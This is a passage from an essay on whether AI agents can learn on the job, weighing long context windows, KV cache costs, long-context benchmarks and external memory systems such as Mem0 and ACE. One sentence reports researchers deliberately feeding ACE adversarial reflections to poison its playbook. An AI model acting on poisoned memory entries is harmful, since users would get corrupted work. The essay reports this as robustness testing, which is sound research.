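The trial tests the premise only indirectly, though. It compared people with and without a tool and did not follow any AI system over months to see whether it improved. The interviews and the breakdown by familiarity are suggestive at best, and Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks for firm conclusions about subgroups. The AI's unreliability also contributed to the slowdown, since developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. When METR let agents attempt some of these projects' issues alone,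 they often got the core of the change right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. Many of those requirements are written down, so missing them is more a failure to follow instructions than a lack of experience.

METR began a second round in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed completion times by −18 percent for the original developers (confidence interval −38 to +9) and by −4 percent for the new ones (−15 to +9). Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026),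 an outside reanalysis, found a 6 percent speedup overall and a 12 percent speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

METR's other estimates are higher but less reliable. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a loose upper bound. It also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). The 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such self-reports, because its developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

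The shift among the original developers is still a problem for the objection. If it is real, people with years of private knowledge of their projects went from losing time with AI to saving it within about a year, using better models and harnesses that lacked those years of experience. In that case, some of what looked like missing experience in early 2025 was missing ability. The shift does not show that the agents could work without the developers, who were still there to catch the weird cases.

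### Where the premise holds

The premise is weakest in jobs that many people do in much the same way and that firms already staff with beginners. A contact center that loses 60 percent of its workers every year relies largely on recent hires. Each departure costs an estimated $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States, but the center still functions. An agent that never improved beyond the level of a worker in their second month could still be useful there.

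Bookkeeping at the firm that deals with Harlow falls in between. Most of what the clerk learns is facts and preferences, and much of it is in the ledger if the agent knows to look there. The maintainer of an old codebase is worth several newcomers when working on that codebase, and the same is probably true of a lawyer who has spent three years on one case or a salesperson whose clients ask for her by name. Output in these jobs is rarely as easy to count as windshields or solved chats, so the existing learning curves may well understate how much experience matters across the economy.

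The evidence supports the view that learning on the job is indispensable in many occupations, but it doesn't support, as a general rule, Patel's stronger claim that this learning matters more than what people bring to the job. An agent could also get some of that experience by reading on its first day. The rest is mainly what nobody recorded, what only someone with the right judgment would see in the records, and what happens after the agent starts.

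## Can a long context window take the place of learning?

If an agent's session never ended and its context window were long enough, the agent would keep everything that happened after it started the job. The manager's correction about Harlow would still be in context in December, along with every other correction, invoice and supplier complaint, and the weights would never need to change. This is the most direct challenge to the objection's third premise, that context can't carry the improvement a worker makes. Much of its appeal is that it only requires extending a method that already works.

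### The case for very long windows

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this reply. The host of Big Technology Podcast put Patel's complaint to him in the July 2025 episode *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*. Amodei answered that models already learn within the window, and that nothing in machine learning prevents a window of 100 million words, which he called roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. (Over 80 years that is 3,400 words a day, or less than half an hour of talk, so most people hear more, but it would be plenty for one job.) He said the obstacle was serving such a model to customers. He expected long windows to fill many of the gaps Patel had described, though not all of them. A week later, on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe's co-founder John Collison, he predicted windows of 100 million tokens and added that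 developers might train a model specially to learn over them, which suggests that length alone might not be enough.

Patel pressed Amodei on the example of the video editors in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei said an agent could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, ask Patel and his staff questions, and use what it learned to do the job. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought a million tokens could amount to days of human learning, since he would need days or weeks to read a million words.

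They also argued about programming. Amodei said customers there rarely complained that the model hadn't spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the code gives a model the knowledge a new engineer needs six months to learn, the context window has taken the place of learning. He is right about whatever the code contains. But the code doesn't contain reasons that nobody wrote down, like the one behind the backwards-compatibility line in METR's trial. Projects as large as those in the trial also don't fit in a million-token window.

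In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel himself gives a version of the reply that is at least as strong as Amodei's. It includes the idea of fitting six months of work into the context window, and adds that although models need vastly more training data than people do, a company pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After that, what matters is how well a model learns within a session.

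Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, defines continual learning without requiring any change to a model's weights, and calls very long contexts "an angle of attack" on it. Reasoning models sometimes catch their own mistakes partway through a problem, and Epoch argues that those corrections could help with later problems if they stayed in the context window. It also expects long windows and reinforcement learning to support each other. Long windows let developers train models on tasks that last for weeks, and this training could teach the models to stay coherent for that long. But when a single attempt takes weeks, researchers also need weeks to find out whether a new training method works.

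### How a model learns from its context

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around a calculation called attention. In each layer, the network turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and takes an average of their values, in which the better matches count for more:

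output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The shares aᵢ add up to one. Training has fixed the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the text, so three coded invoices in the window change the calculation for a fourth.

Researchers at Anthropic have described one simple mechanism that works this way, the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever came next there more likely to come next again. If the window pairs Harlow with the month of delivery, the next mention of Harlow makes that month more likely. Other behavior looks more like fitting a rule to data. Amodei told Patel that he once gave an early model a list of house sizes and prices and watched it carry out a rough linear regression.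 Researchers have found that a single pass through a small network trained on toy problems can imitate steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. It is still unclear how far this explains what large models do.

Learning in context is much faster than training. One sentence from the manager can change the model's next answer, whereas fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material) usually takes many examples and a separate run. But learning in context is also much less permanent because, as the essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out, nothing carries material from a model's context into its weights.

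In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, then tested what the models could infer from it. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from context, even though fine-tuning is the slower method. One test was reversal, where a model that has met a fact in one direction has to use it in the other. Fine-tuned models could manage reversals when the facts formed part of a larger structure. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context.

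In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Gummadi and Terzi (2026) compared the two methods on invented formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, that no model could have seen before. A model passed if it gave higher probability to strings that obeyed the rules than to strings that broke them. Fine-tuning did better on strings similar to the training examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning depended more on the model and on the tokens that made up the language. A supplier that appears in none of the notes is closer to the second kind of test, where fine-tuning had no advantage. Both studies, however, used compact bodies of material that don't resemble six months of bookkeeping.

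### How much of a job fits in the window

Anthropic's and DeepSeek's current context windows hold a million tokens, and Transformer reports that the longest windows from several companies hold one to two million. According to Epoch, Google tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but did not release it because of the cost.

The amount of work that fits in a million tokens depends almost entirely on what one records. Epoch supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens of text a day, about three research papers. If only the reading is recorded, a window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days, long enough for a new employee to become competent. Epoch then adds six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, or about 60,000 more tokens, and rounds the total up to 100,000 a day. At that rate the same window holds 150 days, still more than the roughly 130 working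 days in six months.

Screenshots change the result completely. Epoch assumes 250 tokens for each image and two images a second, so a million tokens lasts

1,000,000 ÷ (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes. A window of 15 million tokens then holds eight hours and twenty minutes, roughly one working day. Epoch says that ten billion tokens would cover eight months of computer use, but this counts every hour of the day and night. With eight-hour days, it would cover nearly 700 working days.

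Neither extreme describes a real agent very well. A bookkeeping agent doesn't need two images a second of a ledger that changes twice a minute, but it produces much more text than a person reads. At 140 invoices a day and 5,000 tokens per invoice, including tool calls, the agent that deals with Harlow would add 700,000 tokens a day and fill a million-token window on its second afternoon. Six months of work would take 91 million tokens, close to the length Amodei has talked about. The estimate is least favorable for work that depends on images and sound, such as Patel's video editing.

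Epoch reported that context lengths had been growing by a factor of 30 a year, and at that pace they would go from a million tokens to 91 million in little more than a year. Commercially available models have not kept up that pace. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million tokens when Epoch wrote, and Anthropic's and DeepSeek's latest models have the same. Patel told Amodei in February that windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. He exaggerated, since a million tokens is about eight times 128,000, but he was right that growth had slowed.

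### The cost of keeping it there

As a model writes, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so providers store them instead of recalculating them for each new token. This store is the KV cache. Amodei told Patel that longer windows were a matter of engineering and not of research, and the main engineering problem he named was storing this cache in the memory of the processors and moving it around. Every layer keeps one key and one value for each of its key-value heads, which are parts of the attention calculation that run side by side. So the size is

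bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the head dimension is the length of each key or value. The first large model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had 95 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number:

2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes.

Storing one token, such as a short word, takes nearly 400 kilobytes. A million tokens take 389 gigabytes, and 15 million take 5.8 terabytes. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 processors, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so it could serve two agents with 15 million tokens each and have some space left for the model's weights.

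DeepSeek has since reduced the figure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the context. This is 437 times less than for the first model, a ratio consistent with the formula's result for that model. At that size, 15 million tokens take 13 gigabytes, and the rack could in principle hold about a thousand contexts of that length. However, the model has a limit of one million tokens, so the storage figure for longer contexts is an extrapolation and doesn't show whether the model could use them.

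Much of the saving comes from methods that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced. In some layers, the model compresses the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, scores the entries with little compute, and runs full attention only on the best matches. In others, it compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. It keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives the cache size for each type of layer with 32 contexts of 64,000 tokens. This works out to 320 bytes per token in each of 21 lightly compressed layers and 8 bytes in each of 20 heavily compressed ones, or 6,880 bytes per token in all. DeepSeek's newer model saves more by sharing one set of keys and values across several layers and storing each number in half a byte.

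Sparse attention, which chooses only a few matches, mainly saves computation. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the context length. DeepSeek reports that its newest model uses only a quarter more computation per generated token with a context of a million tokens than with one of 4,000. Linear attention instead replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state that the model updates as it reads. Memory use then stops growing, but new material has to displace old. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), which updates a similar compact memory during reading, could find facts in contexts 32 times longer than those it was trained on, but had trouble retaining earlier subjects when it moved to new ones.

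The table shows what six months of work, or 130 working days, would require at DeepSeek's oldest and newest rates.

| What the context records | Tokens per day | Tokens in six months | Cache at 389,120 bytes per token | Cache at 890 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a person reads | 30,000 | 3.9 million | 1.5 terabytes | 3.5 gigabytes |
| Reading and thinking, by Epoch AI's estimate | 100,000 | 13 million | 5.1 terabytes | 12 gigabytes |
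| 140 invoices with their tool calls | 700,000 | 91 million | 35 terabytes | 81 gigabytes |
| Two screenshots a second for eight hours | 14.4 million | 1.9 billion | 730 terabytes | 1.7 terabytes |

Storage therefore no longer looks like a serious obstacle for text. The cache can even be stored on an ordinary disk while the agent is idle. Storing the cache would still be expensive for an agent that learned by watching a screen.

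### Accuracy as the context grows

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them poorly. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysis across a whole collection of documents. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80. With a million, Gemini fell to 51, and the other two models that could take that much text scored far lower, one of them 12. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both from 2025, and DeepSeek claims strong million-token results for its larger V4 model, so the drop is probably smaller for the best current models. But the task is close to what the forty-first supplier requires, because the agent would have to notice an unstated pattern across records.

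Agents that have to act on what they read show a similar decline. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70 percent of tasks when the description of their surroundings was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 percent. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. Open-weight models started about level with most frontier models, but at the longer lengths the frontier models did two to three times as well. Models that fetched more material with their tools tended to do better, so part of the decline may come from agents not looking things up thoroughly enough.

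Longer contexts also made models more likely to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all but one were less accurate at the longer length. Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers to 3 percent of these at 32,000 tokens and 12 percent at 128,000, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 42 to 54 percent. Both are fairly old open-weight models. If stronger ones have any of the same tendency, an agent with notes on forty suppliers in its context might confidently attribute one supplier's habits to another that the notes don't cover.

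*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) is the most recent of these tests and includes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The best models did well on several of the basic tasks at around 128,000 tokens, but every model's performance collapsed on harder versions. A company's claim that its model can find a sentence anywhere in a million tokens is therefore little evidence that the model can reason over them.

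*MSA* (2026), however, adds sparse attention to a small model and reports that the model's question-answering score fell by only 8.8 percent as the surrounding text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. The unmodified model's score had collapsed by 512,000 tokens. Amodei's figure of 100 million tokens is therefore technically within reach, at least for finding relevant passages among many irrelevant ones. Drawing on experience at work is harder, because most of an agent's past is slightly relevant and some of it is out of date.

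When Patel raised the decline in quality, Amodei said that a company may train a model on short contexts and then serve it at long ones, where it works less well but still well enough to offer. On this account, the remedy is to train at the longer length. Patel suggested that this would mean fewer training examples for the same amount of computation, but the conversation moved on before Amodei answered. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel saw a larger problem in Amodei's explanation. If skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, he saw little reason to expect practice on office tasks to carry over to building a business. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. He probably was, since a weakness at handling unfamiliar lengths need not extend to unfamiliar subjects.

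Length may also be the wrong thing to train for. Books and reports are long, but they seldom show someone making a mistake, being corrected and doing better the next week. A model trained on many examples of this might learn much more from a manager's corrections than one trained only on long novels. This would fit what Amodei told Collison about training models specially to learn over their context, and it could be tested without changing the length of the window.

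### Whether learning requires compression

Patel's main objection in June was that an agent can't keep adding to its KV cache as it learns from more users. He called this "just not scalable" and unlike human learning. People compress their experience instead of storing all of it, and Patel thinks the compression helps them generalize. A few people can recall random tables of numbers years later, as faithfully as a model holds the text in its window, but this doesn't make them noticeably better at their jobs. He also thought it wasteful that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computation to serve users while the models retain nothing from it.

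The point about scale is strong for a company that wants one model to learn from all its customers, but weaker for an agent with one employer. An agent that reads and thinks 100,000 tokens per working day would accumulate 260 million tokens in ten years. At DeepSeek's newest rate of storage per token, that is about 230 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

The point about generalization is harder to answer. A clerk who has dealt with forty suppliers has forgotten most of the invoices but has learned to check the delivery date. An agent with a complete record of those invoices has the evidence for that habit but may not have formed it. Compressed attention doesn't solve this problem, because it merges tokens at a fixed rate and so gives a manager's correction no more space than routine filing of the same length.

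The best answer is that compression can happen outside the weights. Epoch suggests that a model could use its idle time to review recent work, draw connections and put the conclusions into its context. Developers could also optimize a set of keys and values directly, so that it holds more than a written summary of the same size. Either way, the agent could keep the full record and go back to it if a conclusion turned out to be wrong, which a clerk can't do with invoices she has forgotten. The studies by Lampinen and Chaudhry and by Gummadi and Terzi also suggest that a model can generalize from knowledge that isn't in its weights, although neither study tested experience on this scale.

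A model could also learn through both its context and its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a training method that uses written feedback to improve a model's context while adjusting the weights more slowly. The paper reports that this method needs as little as a third of the examples required when training the weights alone. That supports Patel's view that some learning should return to the weights, but the method also relies on the context for part of the learning.

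The simplest form of compression for the invoice agent would be a single sentence: "Check the delivery date for new suppliers, because several bill late." With that sentence in its window, the agent wouldn't need to search 91 million tokens when the forty-first supplier's invoice arrived. But the sentence is a written note, and the agent would first have to realize it was worth writing.

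## Can written notes and external memory take its place?

The reminder to check new suppliers' delivery dates takes up about fifteen tokens, and a text file can hold it indefinitely. If an agent can write down enough of what it works out and find it again at the right moment, developers can provide memory by engineering the harness, without waiting for a model that changes its own weights. This approach requires less from the hardware than a 100-million-token context window does, but it relies more on the model, which has to decide what is worth keeping.

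### Lambert's answer to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* in reply to Patel's first essay. He argued that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current course, and that Patel is wrong to want language models to resemble people. He compared the industry to engineers who have given up building a bird and are trying to turn the Wright brothers' aircraft into a 737 as fast as possible. He concluded that systems built on language models will learn continually, but not in the way people do.

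Lambert thought Patel had trouble getting humanlike work out of models because the technology was still at an early stage. Such work takes a lot of context and quick thinking, and he thought models were starting to manage both. ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him, and he expected the much stronger models of the following 18 months to make it seem "magical". Transformer quotes his claim that scaling alone will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

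The aircraft comparison is fair in that a machine can do a job without copying how an animal does it. The machine still has to do the job, though, and it is uncertain whether stored text can produce the kind of improvement Patel saw in his editors. Lambert's evidence is his own experience of one product, which is about as weak as Patel's 5 out of 10. Lambert also wrote that people may want AI to augment human labor rather than replace it. This doesn't weaken Patel's strong conclusion, because a company can sell bookkeepers a very good assistant without having built anything that could replace a bookkeeper.

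Lambert leaves the engineering vague, but an agent could keep notes even if nobody finds a safe way to update its weights in use. At the end of each task, it could write a few short notes for the harness to load in every later session, along with fuller documentation that stays on disk until needed. If the current task gets half of a million-token window and the agent adds 1,000 tokens of short notes a day, the other half would take 500 days to fill. By then the firm will probably have moved to a newer model, which inherits the notes and can condense them. The notes only have to cover what is particular to the firm, because the ordinary training of each new model supplies the general ability.

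Writing useful notes is the difficult step. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself won't, which means separating what it has learned since it was deployed from what was already in its weights. The text that models train on gives them little practice at this, but developers could provide it. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, a fresh copy would attempt a similar task with those notes, and developers would use the second copy's score to train the model both to write notes and to use them. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Researchers have begun to train memory in a roughly similar way. *Uni-Mem* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a memory manager, the component that decides what an agent stores.

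### One correction in five kinds of memory

Suppose the manager had explained a little more on Monday: "Harlow bills a month late because its office waits for the drivers' delivery slips. Go by the date on the slip." The message contains a fact, an instruction and a reason. The reason would help the agent recognize a case that the instruction doesn't fit, though it looks like the least useful part on Tuesday.

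In compaction, when the token count reaches a limit, the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what the next task will be. Reloading is automatic because the summary stays in the window. Monday's summary might keep the instruction about slips but drop the reason. The next compaction works from that summary, so it can't recover the reason.

Repeated rewriting can also destroy a record all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this, which it calls context collapse, in which a model rewrote its full memory after every task. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite shrank the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the same model achieved without any memory. This is a single case, but any method that lets a model rewrite its whole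 record runs the same risk.

A model with a notepad can save information while still working on a task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model in Claude Code decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. The agent might write "Harlow: book by slip date". This note preserves the instruction in a form that will still be right next month, but omits the reason because a short note has little room for it.

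A firm with years of notes needs a way to fetch the few that matter. The usual method, retrieval, turns each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes an embedding for the current question too and loads the stored texts whose lists are closest to it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, combine retrieval with a procedure for extracting facts from conversation. After each exchange, a language model φ receives a running summary S of the whole conversation, the last few messages and the new exchange, and returns a set of candidate facts:

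φ(S, recent messages, new exchange) = {ω₁, ω₂, …, ωₙ}

For each candidate fact, the system retrieves the ten most similar memories it already has. The model then chooses whether to add the fact, use it to update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

From the manager's message, Mem0 might extract "Harlow bills a month late", "Harlow's office waits for delivery slips" and "Date Harlow entries by the slip". If Mem0 had an older memory that Harlow entries go by the invoice date, the model should delete it, which neither compaction nor a simple notepad does reliably. But the reason and the instruction are now separate items, and a later search may return one without the other. Retrieval also depends on how closely the new text resembles the stored memories. An invoice from another haulier might bring up the memories about Harlow, but one from a late-billing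 stationery supplier probably wouldn't.

Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, tested it on ten long conversations between pairs of people about their daily lives, with around 200 questions on each. A second language model graded the answers, and Mem0 scored 26 percent higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's memory feature. It also used over 90 percent fewer tokens than sending the full conversation each time. But the conversations averaged only 26,000 tokens, so nearly forty of them would fit in a million-token window. The questions tested recall, so the results don't show whether Mem0 would help an agent get better at a job. The developers also left out the dataset's unanswerable questions because these had no reference answers, so they didn't test whether the system claims to remember things that nobody told it.

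ACE, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps a playbook of separate entries and never rewrites it as a whole. It uses three copies of one model. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from what went right or wrong. The curator turns the lessons into new entries, and ordinary software, not a language model, merges them into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it has been helpful or harmful. A further step removes duplicates by comparing embeddings.

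After Monday, the playbook might include an entry that Harlow's invoices should be held until the delivery slips arrive, that the slip date determines the month, and that other hauliers may work the same way. A playbook can include the reason and even the generalization, if the reflector produces it. Later updates don't change the entry unless they concern Harlow. The whole playbook normally goes into the window, so the model would have the entry about hauliers in context when it processed a stationery supplier's invoice, but it might not make the connection.

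Finally, an agent can save a procedure. In Claude Code this is a skill, a set of instructions for a type of task that the harness loads only when the user calls for it or the model selects it as relevant. A skill for freight invoices might explain how to find the matching slip, read the date from the scan and post the entry, and could include a small program for the matching. Code preserves the action more exactly than a sentence would. However, a program that looks for the date in the top right corner of the slip will fail when Harlow redesigns the form, and it doesn't record why the date mattered.

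### What ACE achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, such as email and a file system, that an agent operates by writing code. They also used two financial tests. FiNER requires the model to assign items in company filings to one of 139 categories, which is similar to coding invoices, and Formula requires it to apply financial concepts and do calculations. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles in every test, so the improvement could not have come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one.

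In one setting, ACE built its playbook before the test by going through training tasks up to five times. In the other, it worked through the test tasks in order and updated the playbook after each one, which is closer to learning on the job. ACE was compared with methods including worked examples in the prompt; MIPROv2 and GEPA, which search for better instructions; and Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model maintains its own notes.

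| Method | When it adapts | Given correct answers? | AppWorld average | Financial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Worked examples | Beforehand | Yes | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| MIPROv2 | Beforehand | Yes | – | 70.9 |
| GEPA | Beforehand | Yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | Beforehand | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | Beforehand | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Yes | – | 71.8 |
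| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE | During the test | Yes | – | 76.6 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 59.5 | 72.9 |

ACE's 17-point gain on AppWorld without changing any weights is substantial, and it counts against Patel's remark that adjusting the standing instructions produces nothing like learning. A warm-up on the training tasks somewhat inflated ACE's online score of 59.5. Without it, ACE scored 56.1, which reduces its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet from 7.6 points to 4.2. In the version prepared beforehand, ACE gained 12.7 of its 17 points without the reflector or repeated passes, so most of the benefit came from the simplest part of the design.

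ACE did well on AppWorld without correct answers because the agent could see whether its code had run. On FiNER, the model got no feedback on whether it had chosen the right category, and the online version of ACE scored 67.3, below the 70.7 the same model scored without a playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet also fell below that baseline, to 68.3. ACE's playbook had filled with lessons from mistakes that the model took for successes. Zhang and colleagues separately fed ACE harmful reflections on purpose, and it scored below the unaided model only when every update was adversarial. The FiNER result suggests that reflections can also lower performance when they aren't meant to harm, if the model gets no feedback.

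An accounts department is more like FiNER than AppWorld. The ledger accepts a Harlow entry in the wrong month without raising an error, so the agent learns of the mistake only if the manager notices it. A clerk has the same problem, but she can ask whether an entry is right.

None of the methods in the table trains the weights, so the experiments don't show how a playbook compares with fine-tuning on the same material. They do address the worry about cost. When ACE ran on GPT-5.1, the provider had already stored the calculations for 91.8 percent of its input tokens, which cut the bill for input by 82.6 percent. A later paper, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), has an agent revise both the context and the procedure for building it. The paper reports better results than ACE with fewer context tokens and 4.8 times fewer trial runs. Its contexts range from 1,500 to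 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

### Memory in the products

Claude Code combines several of these mechanisms. People can write instruction files for an entire organization, for one user across all projects, for a project team, or for one person on one project. They can also limit a rule to certain files, and the harness then loads it when the model opens a matching file. A rule about Harlow attached to the freight folder would therefore use no tokens while the agent was doing payroll. By default, the model also writes its own notes, with a separate set for each code repository. Subagents, the helpers a main agent starts for part of a job, can keep their own notes. According to the blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the harness reloads those notes too after compaction, but it reloads rules for particular folders only when the model next reads a file there.

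Chat products handle memory more simply. Transformer describes Claude's memory of its users as a separate database that the model can consult much as it would a web link or attached file. The newsletter Pathways AI, writing after the summer of 2026, still describes all continual learning in current agents as this kind of explicit storage, with harnesses assembling large collections of text files and inserting them at what should be the right moment.

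Anthropic advises people to keep each instruction file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less consistently. Five lines for each of forty suppliers would fill the file. Zhang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant themselves. The two positions may be compatible, since a playbook offers strategies that the model can use or ignore, whereas Anthropic's advice concerns instructions that it should always obey, such as a note about Harlow. A firm with hundreds of such rules would have to keep most of them out of the context window and rely on the harness or the model to fetch them.

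The same documentation tells users to add an instruction when Claude makes a mistake for the second time, or when they retype a correction from the previous week. A person therefore does much of the learning by noticing the pattern, deciding that it will matter again and wording the rule. The model's automatic notes do some of this work, but an agent working without supervision would have to do all of it.

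### How memory goes wrong

The most common failure is recording a decision without its reason. A documented case is Patel's optimization, which Claude Code undid after compaction. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* describes keeping the rationale next to any decision of consequence. For example, if an instruction to use a certain format for error messages also explains that other programs read the error code and people read the message, the next reader can judge whether a proposed change would break anything. The reason also helps when a rule meets a case it wasn't written for. If Harlow one day sends a bill for storing pallets in its warehouse, there will be no driver and no slip. An agent that knows why the rule "book by slip date" exists can see that it doesn't apply, while an agent with only the rule may look for a slip or match the bill to the wrong one.

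Models also bring up irrelevant notes. Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory routinely leads it to end an answer with an unrelated detail from the user's history, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. This is only irritating in a chat, but the equivalent in a ledger would be to date every haulier's invoices by the slip, including those of a haulier whose slips record when the goods were collected. Better retrieval should help, since the model can't misuse a note it never sees. But strict retrieval would also withhold the Harlow note from the agent handling the stationery supplier, where it would have been useful, because generalizing requires the same loose matching that causes false matches.

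An early mistake in an agent's notes can affect its later work. Suppose that on its first day the agent had decided on its own that Harlow's printed dates were errors, and had written "Harlow's paperwork is unreliable". On later days it would read this as fact and might start to query correct amounts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on automatic prompt improvement in which a model repeatedly revised its instructions for writing software tests. The revisions converged on nearly identical, generic instructions, and improved prompts often kept the faults of the ones they started from. ACE's counters are meant to catch bad entries, and they work when the outcome of a task is visible. But on FiNER, the model that wrote a misleading entry also judged whether the entry had helped.

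Facts go out of date, too. At each month end, the agent adds an estimated cost for the Harlow bill that hasn't come yet. In July, Harlow's drivers switch to electronic slips and its invoices start to arrive on time. If the agent keeps adding the estimate, the firm counts the same deliveries twice. Mem0 would delete the old fact if someone mentioned the change. A variant that stores facts as a network of linked names marks the old link as invalid but keeps it, so that the system can still answer questions about the past. Both depend on a message that contradicts the memory, but no one tells the agent that Harlow has changed. It has to notice that the earlier invoices no longer fit its note. Anthropic asks users to review their files periodically for outdated or conflicting instructions, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

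People make all of these mistakes too, and an experienced clerk might go on adding the estimate for months. But someone else can at least inspect written memory and delete a belief from it, which is impossible with a clerk and hard with a model's weights. If a manager finds and deletes the sentence about unreliable paperwork, the agent will behave as if it had never held that belief.

### What a note can carry

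Unlike Patel's pupils, professional saxophonists routinely learn new pieces from written instructions, in the form of sheet music. They already have the skills, so the page only has to specify which to use next. A language model is in a similar position for most office work. It can already read a delivery slip, post an entry, write a polite reminder and cut a rambling paragraph, and a note can specify how a particular manager wants each task done.

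The results on the two financial tests fit this account. When ACE had correct answers to learn from, its playbook raised the model's score from 67.5 to 85.5 on Formula, but only from 70.7 to 78.3 on FiNER. Formula depends largely on rules that can be written down, and a model that can calculate only needs to be told which rule to use. FiNER requires fine distinctions among 139 categories, and those distinctions are probably harder to put into words. The tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

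Notes can include examples as well as rules. Anything a model learned about Patel's style from the paragraphs he rewrote came from text in its context window, so saving the original and rewritten paragraphs and loading them next time should restore most of it. A description such as "Patel likes short, direct sentences" would preserve much less than the paragraphs themselves. This part of Patel's complaint is therefore about record-keeping. Saving the source text should work for anything a model learns in context, as long as the material is short enough to reload and someone keeps the right part.

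His other complaint is more serious. He found that no general feedback made the models much better at choosing clips. If a model can't tell a funny clip from a dull one even with dozens of labeled examples in its context window, storing the examples won't help. A reflector won't help either, because it is the same model and can't write down a difference it can't detect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that where no model can extract a useful lesson, the playbook won't contain one. Pathways AI adds that even structured interviews usually fail to get most of an expert's tacit knowledge into words, so asking the editor for her rules would recover only part of what she knows.

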